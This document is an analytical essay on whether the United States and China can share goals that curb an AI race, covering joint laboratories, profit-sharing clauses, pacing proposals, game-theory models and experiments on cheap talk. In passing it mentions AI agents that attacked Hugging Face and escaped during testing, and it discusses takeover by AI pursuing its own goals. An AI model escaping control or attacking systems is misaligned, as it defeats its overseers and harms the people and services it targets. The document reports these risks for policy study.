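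Auditors of a joint aid program could count the money, the computing hours and the engineers who finished their training. A donor might still leave the program to spend the same money on tying poorer countries to its own companies' chips and models, since Washington and Beijing both want those customers.

However, neither power needs the other for this work or for building medical software. A shared system for detecting disease outbreaks would come closer to a common goal because each country would need the other's hospital data, but it would give neither a reason to slow the development of its most advanced models.

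### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, lets its member states share machines that would be very expensive for any one of them to build. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter counterpart for AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Under a worldwide moratorium, only the consortium would be allowed to build the most advanced AI.

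Members of the consortium would have to contribute money, chips and some of their best researchers, and close competing programmes at home. The United States would give up the most, since its companies are ahead. Scientists from every member state could see what happened inside the shared laboratory, but not whether a government kept a secret laboratory elsewhere, so the consortium would need the same inspections of computing clusters as a safety agreement. A member would have the most to gain from leaving once its scientists had learned enough to continue the work at home.

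Physicists at CERN can publish what they find because a new particle gives no military advantage. A joint laboratory that built AGI could not safely publish everything, and its members would have to agree on who held the finished model and who could use it. A joint laboratory for safety research alone would avoid these problems and cost far less. It would also leave every national AI programme running.

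### An agreed share of the gains

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became large relative to the world economy. States could make a similar promise in a treaty. It would make sense to sign it now, because nobody knows who will win and so every government has a reason to insure itself against losing.

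Worley's invented example of two companies competing for a $4 trillion market shows how such a promise could reduce the pressure to hurry. If the companies agreed beforehand to split the revenue equally, each would make $1 trillion after costs no matter which finished first, and neither would earn more by skipping a month of tests.

After the race, however, the winner could make another $2 trillion by refusing to pay. Large companies publish accounts, so auditors might notice the missing money, but somebody would still have to make the winner pay. Governments worry more about military superiority, which is much harder to divide by treaty than profits.

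### Whether racing serves anyone's interest

Governments will compare each of these goals with what they could get by racing. The usual argument for racing is that AGI may arrive soon and that whoever controls it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept these assumptions for most of their argument but conclude that racing is bad even for the likely winner.

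The first goal rival states could share is avoiding the dangers of AI. Supporters of racing often hope that technical research will produce "aligned" AI, which acts as its makers intend. That would prevent a takeover by AI with goals of its own, but other dangers would remain. A small group could misuse an obedient system, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion. Competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines, or a series of rapid disruptions could wear down society until it collapsed. Laws and international agreements could help with these dangers, but they take time to make.

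A race would also damage the technical research. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Many safety tests are also pointless if a government is unwilling to stop when a system fails one.

Winning an AI race may also be worth less than it appears. AI that could defeat a country with today's systems might not defeat one whose systems are only slightly less advanced. Leading companies cannot yet stop the best-equipped state spies from stealing their models, and a government that expected to lose could sabotage the leader's data centres.

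The paper works through the argument using a series of payoff tables, which the table below combines. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, but only their order matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither country races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back while its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
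| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. By the end, it does best if neither races, so it has good reason to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

The last row is the most open to challenge. Accounting for the dangers and doubts about the prize only makes racing alone equal in value to mutual restraint. Mutual restraint becomes clearly better when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise its value from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation to work, which their opponents deny. They leave aside how likely cooperation on the necessary scale is. In every row, including the last, a country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing than by showing restraint. They take no position on that case because they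 think no government is certain to race and each government's conduct affects the other's.

### The case for a lead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He wants the United States and its allies to secure a clear lead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for restraint. The lead would also leave time for safety work, since a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, which a country two months ahead may not dare to do. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable, because AI that improves itself could turn a small secret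 advantage into a decisive one before anybody reacted.

Others have since made parts of the same case. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that America and its allies should keep as large a lead as possible. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain more influence in negotiations and more time to manage risks. They also propose work on verification, so they do not treat the lead as a substitute for an agreement.

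The critics reply that nobody can be sure of getting far enough ahead, and that trying will provoke the rival whose cooperation the leader wants later. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

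Aschenbrenner's side can reasonably reply that an agreement nobody can check rewards the side that cheats. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the company Gladstone AI says that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not yet exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that cooperation needs verification. They also consider deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this might gain some time but could also end in missile strikes on data centres, so they are unsure whether to recommend it.

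Much of the dispute is about how long a lead would last and how much it could improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan leaves time for caution if a lead of several years is achievable and spies cannot erase it. But if the realistic lead is a few months, a single serious delay would use up all of it.

### Slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei wants both pacing and an American lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, had argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task was to avoid helping China catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised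 distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

China's short lag in AI seems at first to count against the delay of one or two years that Amodei would like. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. If American companies delayed their progress by one or two years and Chinese companies kept their present speed, China would end up five to eighteen months ahead.

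ChinaTalk's analysis gives reasons to doubt that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and without that help they would be about thirteen to fourteen months behind. An American slowdown would leave them less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would erase a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it.

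Waiting longer to release finished models would probably preserve the lead, or even widen it. It would do less for safety, since capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing.

So an American government could plausibly slow down and stay ahead, at least for a while, but it is harder to see why China would share that goal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The reaction in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, supports his view of Beijing. The newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry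 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Some critics object to the way Amodei presents his plan. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He would start from what both countries stand to lose. The Toda Peace Institute, discussing a coalition of democracies, similarly argues that states are more likely to see rules as legitimate if they helped write them.

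A similar suspicion exists within the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but a competitor in second place still has reason to ask whether a slower race would keep Anthropic in the lead.

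Pacing could become a common goal if the United States were willing to negotiate over its lead. For example, it might ease some chip controls each time inspectors confirmed that China had kept to a limit on training. China would get something for its restraint, and the United States could stop easing controls if the inspections stopped. The third step of Amodei's plan leaves room for such a bargain, but he also supports tighter controls, which would work against it.

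### A test for any common goal

A goal is specific enough if two officials who distrust each other could agree on whether somebody had broken it. "Thirty days of testing before release" meets this standard, unlike "safe AI." A goal is observable if outsiders can check compliance without relying on the word of the government concerned. It is worth more when pursued jointly than alone if a state would lose something it values when the other side leaves.

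The hardest requirement is that the goal survive a change of government. Jeremie Harris considers a US-China treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects that only a deadly accident would bring the two presidents to negotiate directly, and a later American president could abandon their agreement as easily as they had made it. China's leaders could also change their minds, even without competitive elections. Public opinion offers some continuity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and majorities in both main parties chose "too fast". But people who want slower AI do not necessarily want a deal with Beijing, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared losing the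 lead.

| Goal | Specific? | Observable? | Worth more jointly than alone? | Able to survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | Only as named tests and limits | Partly: large computing clusters are visible, secret models are not | Yes, if one country's escaped system endangers the rest | Possibly: nobody campaigns for losing control, but leaders differ on how real the danger is |
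| A slower pace at the frontier | Not yet: nobody has an agreed measure of the frontier | Partly: limits on chips are easier to check than limits on capability | Yes, unless one side expects to win outright | Doubtful: many American voters want it, but Trump does not |
| AI for development | Yes, as sums of money and computing hours | Yes | Barely: each power can do most of it alone | Fairly likely, though aid budgets are easy to cut |
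| A joint laboratory | Yes, once members agree on its powers | Inside the laboratory, yes; secret programmes elsewhere, no | Yes, if members close their own programmes; otherwise only a little | Unlikely before it opens, better once members have staff and equipment there |
| A share of the gains | Yes, as a formula | Profits mostly, military advantage hardly at all | Yes, until the winner is known | Doubtful: the winner's government must pay when it has least need of partners |

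Goals that would restrain the two rivals are harder to check than goals that require little of them. Human control of AI has the best chance of being both restrictive and checkable, because negotiators can break it into small obligations. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with one rule, such as a fixed testing period for any system that can attack computer networks, and let inspectors from both countries watch the tests.

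## What game theory says about talk, trust and shared goals

A government that considers holding back on AI has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, provides a way to calculate how confident the government must be in that guess. In this example, Tarvia and Lorne, the two invented neighbours from earlier, each choose once between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Tarvia's payoffs, and Lorne faces the same ones.

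| | Lorne restrains | Lorne races |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvia restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Tarvia races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If Tarvia is sure that Lorne will show restraint, it should do the same, because its payoff is then 4 rather than the 3 it would get by racing. If it is sure that Lorne will race, it should race too, because it then gets 2 rather than 0.

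Usually the Tarvian government is not sure whether Lorne will show restraint or race. Let p be the probability it assigns to Lorne showing restraint. Restraint yields Tarvia 4 if Lorne also shows restraint and nothing if Lorne races, so its expected payoff is 4p. Racing yields 3 if Lorne shows restraint and 2 if Lorne races, so its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3.

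Suppose Tarvia's estimate is 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Tarvia races. If conciliatory speeches and a frank private exchange raise the estimate to 0.75, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so Tarvia holds back. The payoffs are the same, but Tarvia's belief about Lorne has changed, and a hostile speech from Lorne could change it back. An equally large rise from 0.3 to 0.45 would not change Tarvia's choice, because the estimate would still be below the threshold.

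The threshold is above one half, so a government with no idea what its rival will do should race. Because Lorne makes the same calculation, Tarvia also has to estimate how much Lorne trusts it.

### When trust is not enough

The payoff of racing alone might rise from 3 to 5 if Tarvia's leaders decided that a lead in AI would let them dominate the region. Racing would then be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, while restraint would still be worth 4p. Restraint would be best only if p were at least 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so even a government certain of its neighbour's restraint would race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

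A valuable common goal might solve this problem, which no speech can do. Suppose the two countries start a joint programme worth 2 to each, which continues only while both hold back. Mutual restraint is now worth 6 to each. Restraint is best when 6p is at least 3p + 2, so the threshold is 2/3 again. Tarvia still needs to trust Lorne, but enough trust can once more lead it to hold back.

Rhetoric therefore mainly affects beliefs, while a common goal changes payoffs and can also reduce how much two countries need to trust each other. Adding the same 2 to the payoff for mutual restraint in the original assurance game lowers the trust threshold from 2/3 to 2/5.

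The benefit changes the decision only if it depends on both countries' restraint. If Tarvia could build the same medical software whatever Lorne did, its payoff would rise by 2 in all four cells of the table and its decision would stay the same. Stafford and Trager modelled a pact that changes the payoffs, in which a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that gives up a dangerous technology. An early-warning system would also change them by making it less harmful to hold back alone. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0 in the assurance game, a probability of 1/2 that the other country would hold back would be enough to justify restraint.

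Some rhetoric also changes the payoffs. Suppose politicians persuade Tarvians that falling behind would mean the end of their country, so that restraining alone is worth −100. Tarvia would then have to be more than 99% sure that Lorne would hold back before doing so itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which players regard coming second as infinitely bad. They race however large the shared catastrophe, and deploy their systems as if the danger did not exist. Aschenbrenner's warning that the free world's survival is at stake encourages a similar view of losing. Reassurance about China would have little effect on a government that took the warning literally, because even a small remaining doubt would outweigh everything else.

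### Why peaceful words prove little

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected to the idea that players in an assurance game can reach the better outcome simply by talking. Suppose Tarvia's leaders doubt Lorne and have decided to race. They will get 3 if Lorne holds back and 2 if it races, so they want Lorne to hold back and have a reason to promise that Tarvia will too. Leaders who meant to hold back would make the same promise, so Lorne learns nothing about Tarvia's plans from hearing it.

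Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Much diplomatic language about AI fits this definition.

Aumann's argument has a partial answer. If Tarvia expects Lorne to believe the promise, Tarvia does best by keeping it, because mutual restraint has a payoff of 4 and racing alone only 3. So a promise in an assurance game may help two governments that already want the same outcome and are merely nervous. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tarvia would gain most by making the promise, being believed, and then racing, for a payoff of 5. But Lorne cannot see which set of payoffs Tarvia's leaders have in mind.

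If Tarvia's prime minister instead boasts that her country will win the AI race, Lorne becomes more likely to race, which leaves Tarvia worse off whether she means it or not. A leader who cared only about the payoffs in the table would never boast, but real leaders do, so they must expect to gain something else, such as votes or a larger budget. A foreign analyst could therefore explain a boast either as a sign of a plan to race or as an attempt to win those other gains.

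Giving up race language can therefore hurt a politician at home, which makes it slightly more informative than a friendly communiqué. But governments that can spend money without a legislature's approval lose the least by giving it up. A government with a secret programme would also benefit most from a relaxed rival, so it has good reason to sign an agreement against race rhetoric early. Once every government had signed, moderate language would no longer distinguish one from another, and analysts would lose whatever information the boasts had given them. An international body that persuaded states to drop race language but carried out no inspections could make a hidden race easier.

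### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is one that an insincere state would be unwilling to send, and it has to involve more than spending money. Suppose Lorne does not know whether Tarvia has a cautious government, with the payoffs of the assurance game, or an ambitious one that would get 5 from racing alone. If Lorne distrusts Tarvia, both countries race and Tarvia gets 2. Persuading Lorne to restrain itself would raise Tarvia's payoff to 4 if its government is cautious and to 5 if it is ambitious. The ambitious government would gain 3 and the cautious one only 2, so the ambitious government would be willing to spend more on a signal that only required money.

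The signal has to hurt a racing government more than a cautious one. Suppose Tarvia admits foreign inspectors and loses 0.5 because they see some commercial secrets. The cautious government ends up with 3.5, which is better than mutual racing. If the ambitious government admits them, they discover its programme, Lorne races, and Tarvia is left with 1.5, so it would do better to refuse. Delaying a finished system can work in a similar way, since a month matters most to a government trying to be first.

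Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly conclude that verification makes cooperation easier to sustain. In every version of the game they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so it helps if each country can credibly show that it is cooperating. Punishment also depends on verification, because a country cannot punish cheating it has not detected.

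Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the Perry World House collection that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. If exposing these secrets lowered Tarvia's payoff by more than 2, even the cautious government would refuse inspections. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Honest states could then show what they were doing while revealing fewer secrets.

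Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state could signal cooperative intentions, without the need for inspectors, by sharing its research on keeping AI under control. The United States did something similar when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the research would probably make everyone safer, but it is weaker evidence of cooperative intentions than they suggest. By their own argument, no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a government that was racing would also have reason to share the research.

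### Which game the AGI race is

*Against racing to AGI* uses payoff tables to show that the argument about racing depends on whether the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues, who made the argument about common knowledge in their work for RAND, give a formula for telling the two games apart.

In their model, each of two countries chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk mitigation. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A, and the other will receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes control, or conflict between great powers.

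A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of the assurance game.

For example, let A be 100, B 20 and x 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both will accelerate. If it lowers each payoff by 30, they can sustain restraint as long as they trust each other. The trust they need, expressed as a probability, is the gain divided by the loss c. It is 16/30, or about 53%, when c is 30, and about 27% when c is 60. So evidence of danger that both governments accept can partly substitute for reassurance.

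This result depends on the doubtful assumption that the loss from danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, a country whose rival is racing therefore adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer raised the loss from 30 to 50, a country would end up with 10 by joining in and 14 by holding back. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues accept that such a change would alter the game. Anyone who thinks two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one therefore has reason to doubt the usual reply that a country must race if its rival does.

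Game theorists also study races that last for many rounds. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeated with no known end, patient players can cooperate because each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. Cooperation breaks down if they know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both race. Since both will race in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment has no force in the round before, so they race then too, and so on back to the first round.

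The arrival of AGI would also end the game, though nobody knows when it will come. While AGI seems distant, the threat of future racing can deter both countries from accelerating, provided that each gains more per year when both develop steadily than when both accelerate. When AGI seems close, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that accelerates. Forecasts of AGI within a year or two could therefore weaken cooperation even without hostile language about a rival. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND analysis, adds dangers that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and proliferation, to a model of it and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

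### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information about a rival can increase the risk of disaster, even though it seems an obvious remedy for mistrust.

In one game theory model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a ceiling, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.

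Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Reducing enmity always reduces the danger in this model, because a team that is less opposed to a rival's victory has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or "agreeing to common aims". Merging usually helps because it leaves fewer teams. For example, if μ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and one third with three.

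They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 2, enmity 0.5 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

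In each column, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. Teams that know everyone's capability also know when they are close, and a team that is only slightly behind can hope to win by cutting corners. To prevent this, the leader limits its safety level to its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. In the last column, however, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own when risk-taking matters more than skill and enmity is fairly low.

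This supports the worry that an international panel could add to the pressure to race by reporting, accurately, that two countries were close.

This result is less general than it looks, because the model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states that allows for luck. A setting called decisiveness determines how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 98% of the time at a decisiveness of 20.

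When both states' capabilities become public, close rivals cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues found. But states that discover a wide gap compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private. They expect a race to be highly decisive when a new technology refines an existing one, and less so when researchers must search through many possible ideas. By that reasoning, a panel that compared the two countries' models would do more harm if extra chips reliably improved AI than if progress depended on discoveries nobody could plan.

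Hostility also affects what a country does when it learns that it is far behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state whose relations with the leader are only moderately adversarial uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to secure a large lead before negotiating. If Americans gained that lead while telling China that they meant to dominate it, the size of the lead could become a source of danger.

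*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of disaster. When the disaster risk, the pace of safety research and the firms' continuing income are low, racing is the only equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. When they are high, pacing is the only equilibrium. In between, both are possible, and reassurance would have the best chance of making a difference.

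Pacing is harder to sustain in their model if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams there choose their safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does later. Information helps when it lets each side notice and respond to a broken promise. An international body would therefore do better to report whether each country kept to an agreed testing period than to publish a ranking of countries' best models.

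### How a false story could start a real race

Suppose the United States and China are in the assurance game with the original payoffs, and each puts the chance that the other will show restraint at 0.75, so both hold back. Then a series of American speeches about winning the AI race lowers China's estimate to 0.6, and China begins to race. American analysts notice, and the American estimate falls too. A year later, the speeches seem to have predicted the race, even though they were wrong when politicians made them.

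In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, because neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly relaxed its restrictions on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In their view, China is not obviously talking or acting as though it wants to reach superintelligence first, at least in public.

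Rendall and colleagues attribute the story of an AI race largely to Americans. Some of the people who tell it probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The researchers compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They conclude that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the story becomes widely accepted.

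Race rhetoric could plausibly start a race even if leaders don't believe it. An American president might know that China was not racing but suspect that Beijing had believed American speeches and was about to start. He would then have a reason to race first. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller makes a similar argument about war. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a state could attack because it feared that a rival was about to become capable of one.

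The argument is weakest in claiming that American rhetoric influences Chinese decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite an essay in the magazine Palladium for this claim, but offer no evidence that Chinese officials have changed a budget or a programme because of American speeches. Their example of the H200 chips also suggests that Beijing has better evidence than speeches.

The step also depends on how close China is to the threshold. If its leaders put the chance of American restraint at 0.95, a few American boasts would not make them race, while at 0.2 they would be racing already. If they think racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever Americans say. The warning applies if China's leaders are undecided and only moderately trusting. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that they are undecided, but their private estimate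 of American intentions is unknown.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival have contributed to a real race. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a German atomic bomb seriously, but later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues). However, German secrecy rather than boasting had misled him.

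### What the models leave out

The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Abraham and their colleagues do not include speeches. The players choose how fast to go or how much safety to give up, and the modellers specify what the players know. Drawing a conclusion about rhetoric therefore requires a further assumption about how much a given statement changes a government's estimate of its rival. The rise from 0.6 to 0.75 in the example was such an assumption, and the mathematics does not show that a summit declaration could produce it.

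The payoffs are invented too. *Against racing to AGI* ranks the outcomes, which is enough to identify the game but not to calculate the required probability. If the payoff for mutual restraint in the assurance game were 10 instead of 4, the ranking would be the same but the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 2/9. Two analysts could therefore agree that the countries are in an assurance game but disagree about whether reassurance is likely to work.

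Abraham and colleagues assume that the United States and China see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that this may be false. If China cares more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models, being first may be worth less to it. China could then be in an assurance game while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, no amount of Chinese reassurance would persuade the United States to hold back. American reassurance would also fail, because China could work out that the United States meant to race.

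The models also treat each country as a single player, but a president may sincerely promise restraint while Congress funds a crash programme and companies train whatever models they like. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, which is a strong assumption about the United States. A rival has to estimate both whether the president is sincere and whether he can keep his promise.

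Finally, people do not calculate perfectly, unlike the players in these models. In a laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants reacted more to their opponent's last move than to the size of the risk they were taking.

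## Experiments on framing, messages and common goals

Game theorists can calculate how much trust a government needs before it holds back on AI, but not how much trust a speech creates. Experimenters have come closer to measuring this by having people play similar games for money, sometimes changing the game's name and sometimes letting one player send the other a message first. Others have given rival groups a shared task, or shown voters different articles about an AI arms race. The participants were students, pilots, schoolboys and paid online volunteers, so these experiments are only indirect evidence of how a cabinet would behave.

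### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) tested whether a game's name alone could change how people behave in a prisoner's dilemma. One experiment used Stanford undergraduates and another used Israeli pilots. In each, half the players were told they were playing the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game, though the pilots' versions had Hebrew names. The rules and payoffs were the same under both names, and each game lasted several rounds.

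Before the games, residential assistants predicted which students would cooperate, and instructors did the same for the pilots. Their predictions were useless, but the game's name made a large difference. According to *Paper* (2012), a blog summary of the study, first-round cooperation in both experiments was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher, or more, in the Community Game. Cooperation fell in later rounds under both names as players responded to defection by defecting, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

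The people making the predictions also underestimated the effect of the name. When the researchers asked them to predict again under the other name, their forecasts changed by only 15 to 20 points. A speechwriter who thinks the word "race" is harmless could be underestimating its effect in the same way.

The word "community" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to cooperate. In 2012 the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They too found more cooperation under a community name than under a stock-market name when both players chose at the same time. The difference vanished when one player moved first and the other could see the move, and when only one player had a choice to make. So the name seems to work mainly by changing what each player expects the other to do.

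If so, a label has most effect when both sides hear it and know that the other has heard it too. A sentence that the American and Chinese presidents read out together would meet this condition. If a minister quietly dropped the word "race" from her own speeches, foreign officials might not notice or might see no meaning in it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for agreed wording than for one-sided restraint.

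The students and pilots had little information except the name. A government can also use budgets, chip purchases and satellite images to predict what its rival will do, so a label should change its expectations less, though how much less is unknown.

### Promises between strangers

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's objection that a promise to cooperate reveals nothing about a player's plans. Charness recruited 252 people, nearly all of them students, at a university in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with anonymous partners who changed at random. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked a slip of paper to say "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", but was still free to play either.

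Three of the games were assurance games. Option A always paid 70 or 80 pesetas, roughly 50 cents. Option B paid 90 if the partner also chose B, but only 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the game, if the partner chose A. The fourth game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could earn 120 by choosing A against a partner who chose B. The second column of the table, calculated from these payoffs, shows how likely the partner must be to choose B for a player to be justified in choosing B too.

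| Game | Trust needed to choose B | Pairs where both chose B, without messages | Pairs where both chose B, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, B alone pays 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| Assurance game, B alone pays 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% |
| Assurance game, B alone pays 0 | 88% | 17% | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough | Not tested | 2% |

In the assurance games, 95% of the messages promised B, and both players then chose B in 282 of the 315 pairs where such a promise was made. Messages worked about equally well whether the game required moderate or very high trust. Without messages, the share of pairs in which both players chose B fell from 25–35% in the early rounds to about 10%.

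In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised B in 71 of 90 pairs, but both players chose B in only one of those pairs. The students were willing to lie in writing when they gained from it, and their partners did not believe them. A non-binding promise therefore helped a great deal when both players preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting each other, but hardly at all otherwise.

In another version, senders had to choose A or B before they wrote their message. Their behaviour was then closer to Aumann's prediction, and the results did not differ dramatically from those without messages. This suggests that a declaration could affect governments' decisions on a large AI programme if leaders discuss it before they decide, but may have little effect if they sign it after funding the programme.

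Charness also describes a less encouraging experiment by Clark and colleagues. It used an assurance game that required the same 88% trust as his hardest one, but both players sent messages. They promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. Even when both players had promised, only half of their choices were cooperative. A summit at which every government signs the same text looks more like this experiment, so Charness's figures are probably too optimistic a guide to summit declarations.

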